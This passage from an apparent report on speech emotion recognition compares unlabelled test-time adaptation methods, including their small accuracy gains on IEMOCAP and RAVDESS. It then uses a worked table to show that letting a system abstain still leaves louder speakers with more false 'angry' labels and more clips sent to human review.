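Test-time adaptation avoids this by using only unlabelled speech. Dong, Jia and Dang (2026), in *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared 11 such methods. Many of them make the system more certain by minimising the entropy of its output:

H = −Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub> log p<sub>c</sub>

where p<sub>c</sub> is the probability of emotion c. This is a poor fit for emotion, because a clip can convey several at once. It could also entrench overgeneralisation. If the system gives a loud person's calm remark a 60% chance of being angry, becoming more certain means moving further towards the wrong answer.

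In the tests on individual speakers, the best method, FOA, raised accuracy from 67.1% to 67.6% on IEMOCAP and from 72.5% to 73.8% on RAVDESS. The RAVDESS test has only 240 clips, 60 from each of four actors, so the improvement there is three clips. FOA adds a few adjustable vectors to the input and tunes them partly to make the new speaker's features resemble the training data on average, which could correct for a constantly loud voice. The methods that minimise entropy or train on the system's own guesses brought no improvement on average.

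Adaptation helps more when the system's initial accuracy is low. T3A, which uses the system's most confident predictions to recalculate the typical features of each emotion, raised accuracy on RAVDESS from 37.8% to 43.8% for a model trained on IEMOCAP. *Emo-TTA* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) adapted CLAP, a model that matches sounds to written descriptions, and raised its average accuracy over six corpora from 32.6% to 40.5%. The method updates its estimate of each emotion's typical features after every clip and gives uncertain clips less weight. This makes it more stable, but if the system is usually uncertain about unfamiliar voices, it will adapt least to the speakers whose emotions it recognises least accurately.

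Neither Dong and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues report gaps between groups, so it is unknown whether unlabelled adaptation narrows or widens them. The enrolment study measured inequality between individuals but not between women and men.

### Abstaining when unsure

None of these trials tested a system that could decline to answer. The earlier comparison of two calm speakers, one naturally louder than the other, gives some idea of what to expect if a system answered only when it assigned one emotion a probability of at least 80%.

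| Calm clips | Average voice | Louder voice |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled angry if the system always answers | 16% | 31% |
| Labelled angry if it can abstain | 5% | 12% |
| Left unanswered | 33% | 46% |
| Labelled angry, as a share of the clips it answers | 7% | 22% |

Abstaining prevents most of the false alarms for both people. But among the clips the system answers, their false-alarm rates still differ by 15 percentage points, because a loud voice makes the system confident as well as wrong. The system also abstains more often on the louder person's clips. If a company sends unanswered clips to a human listener, the louder person's calls will get more scrutiny, even when that person is calm.
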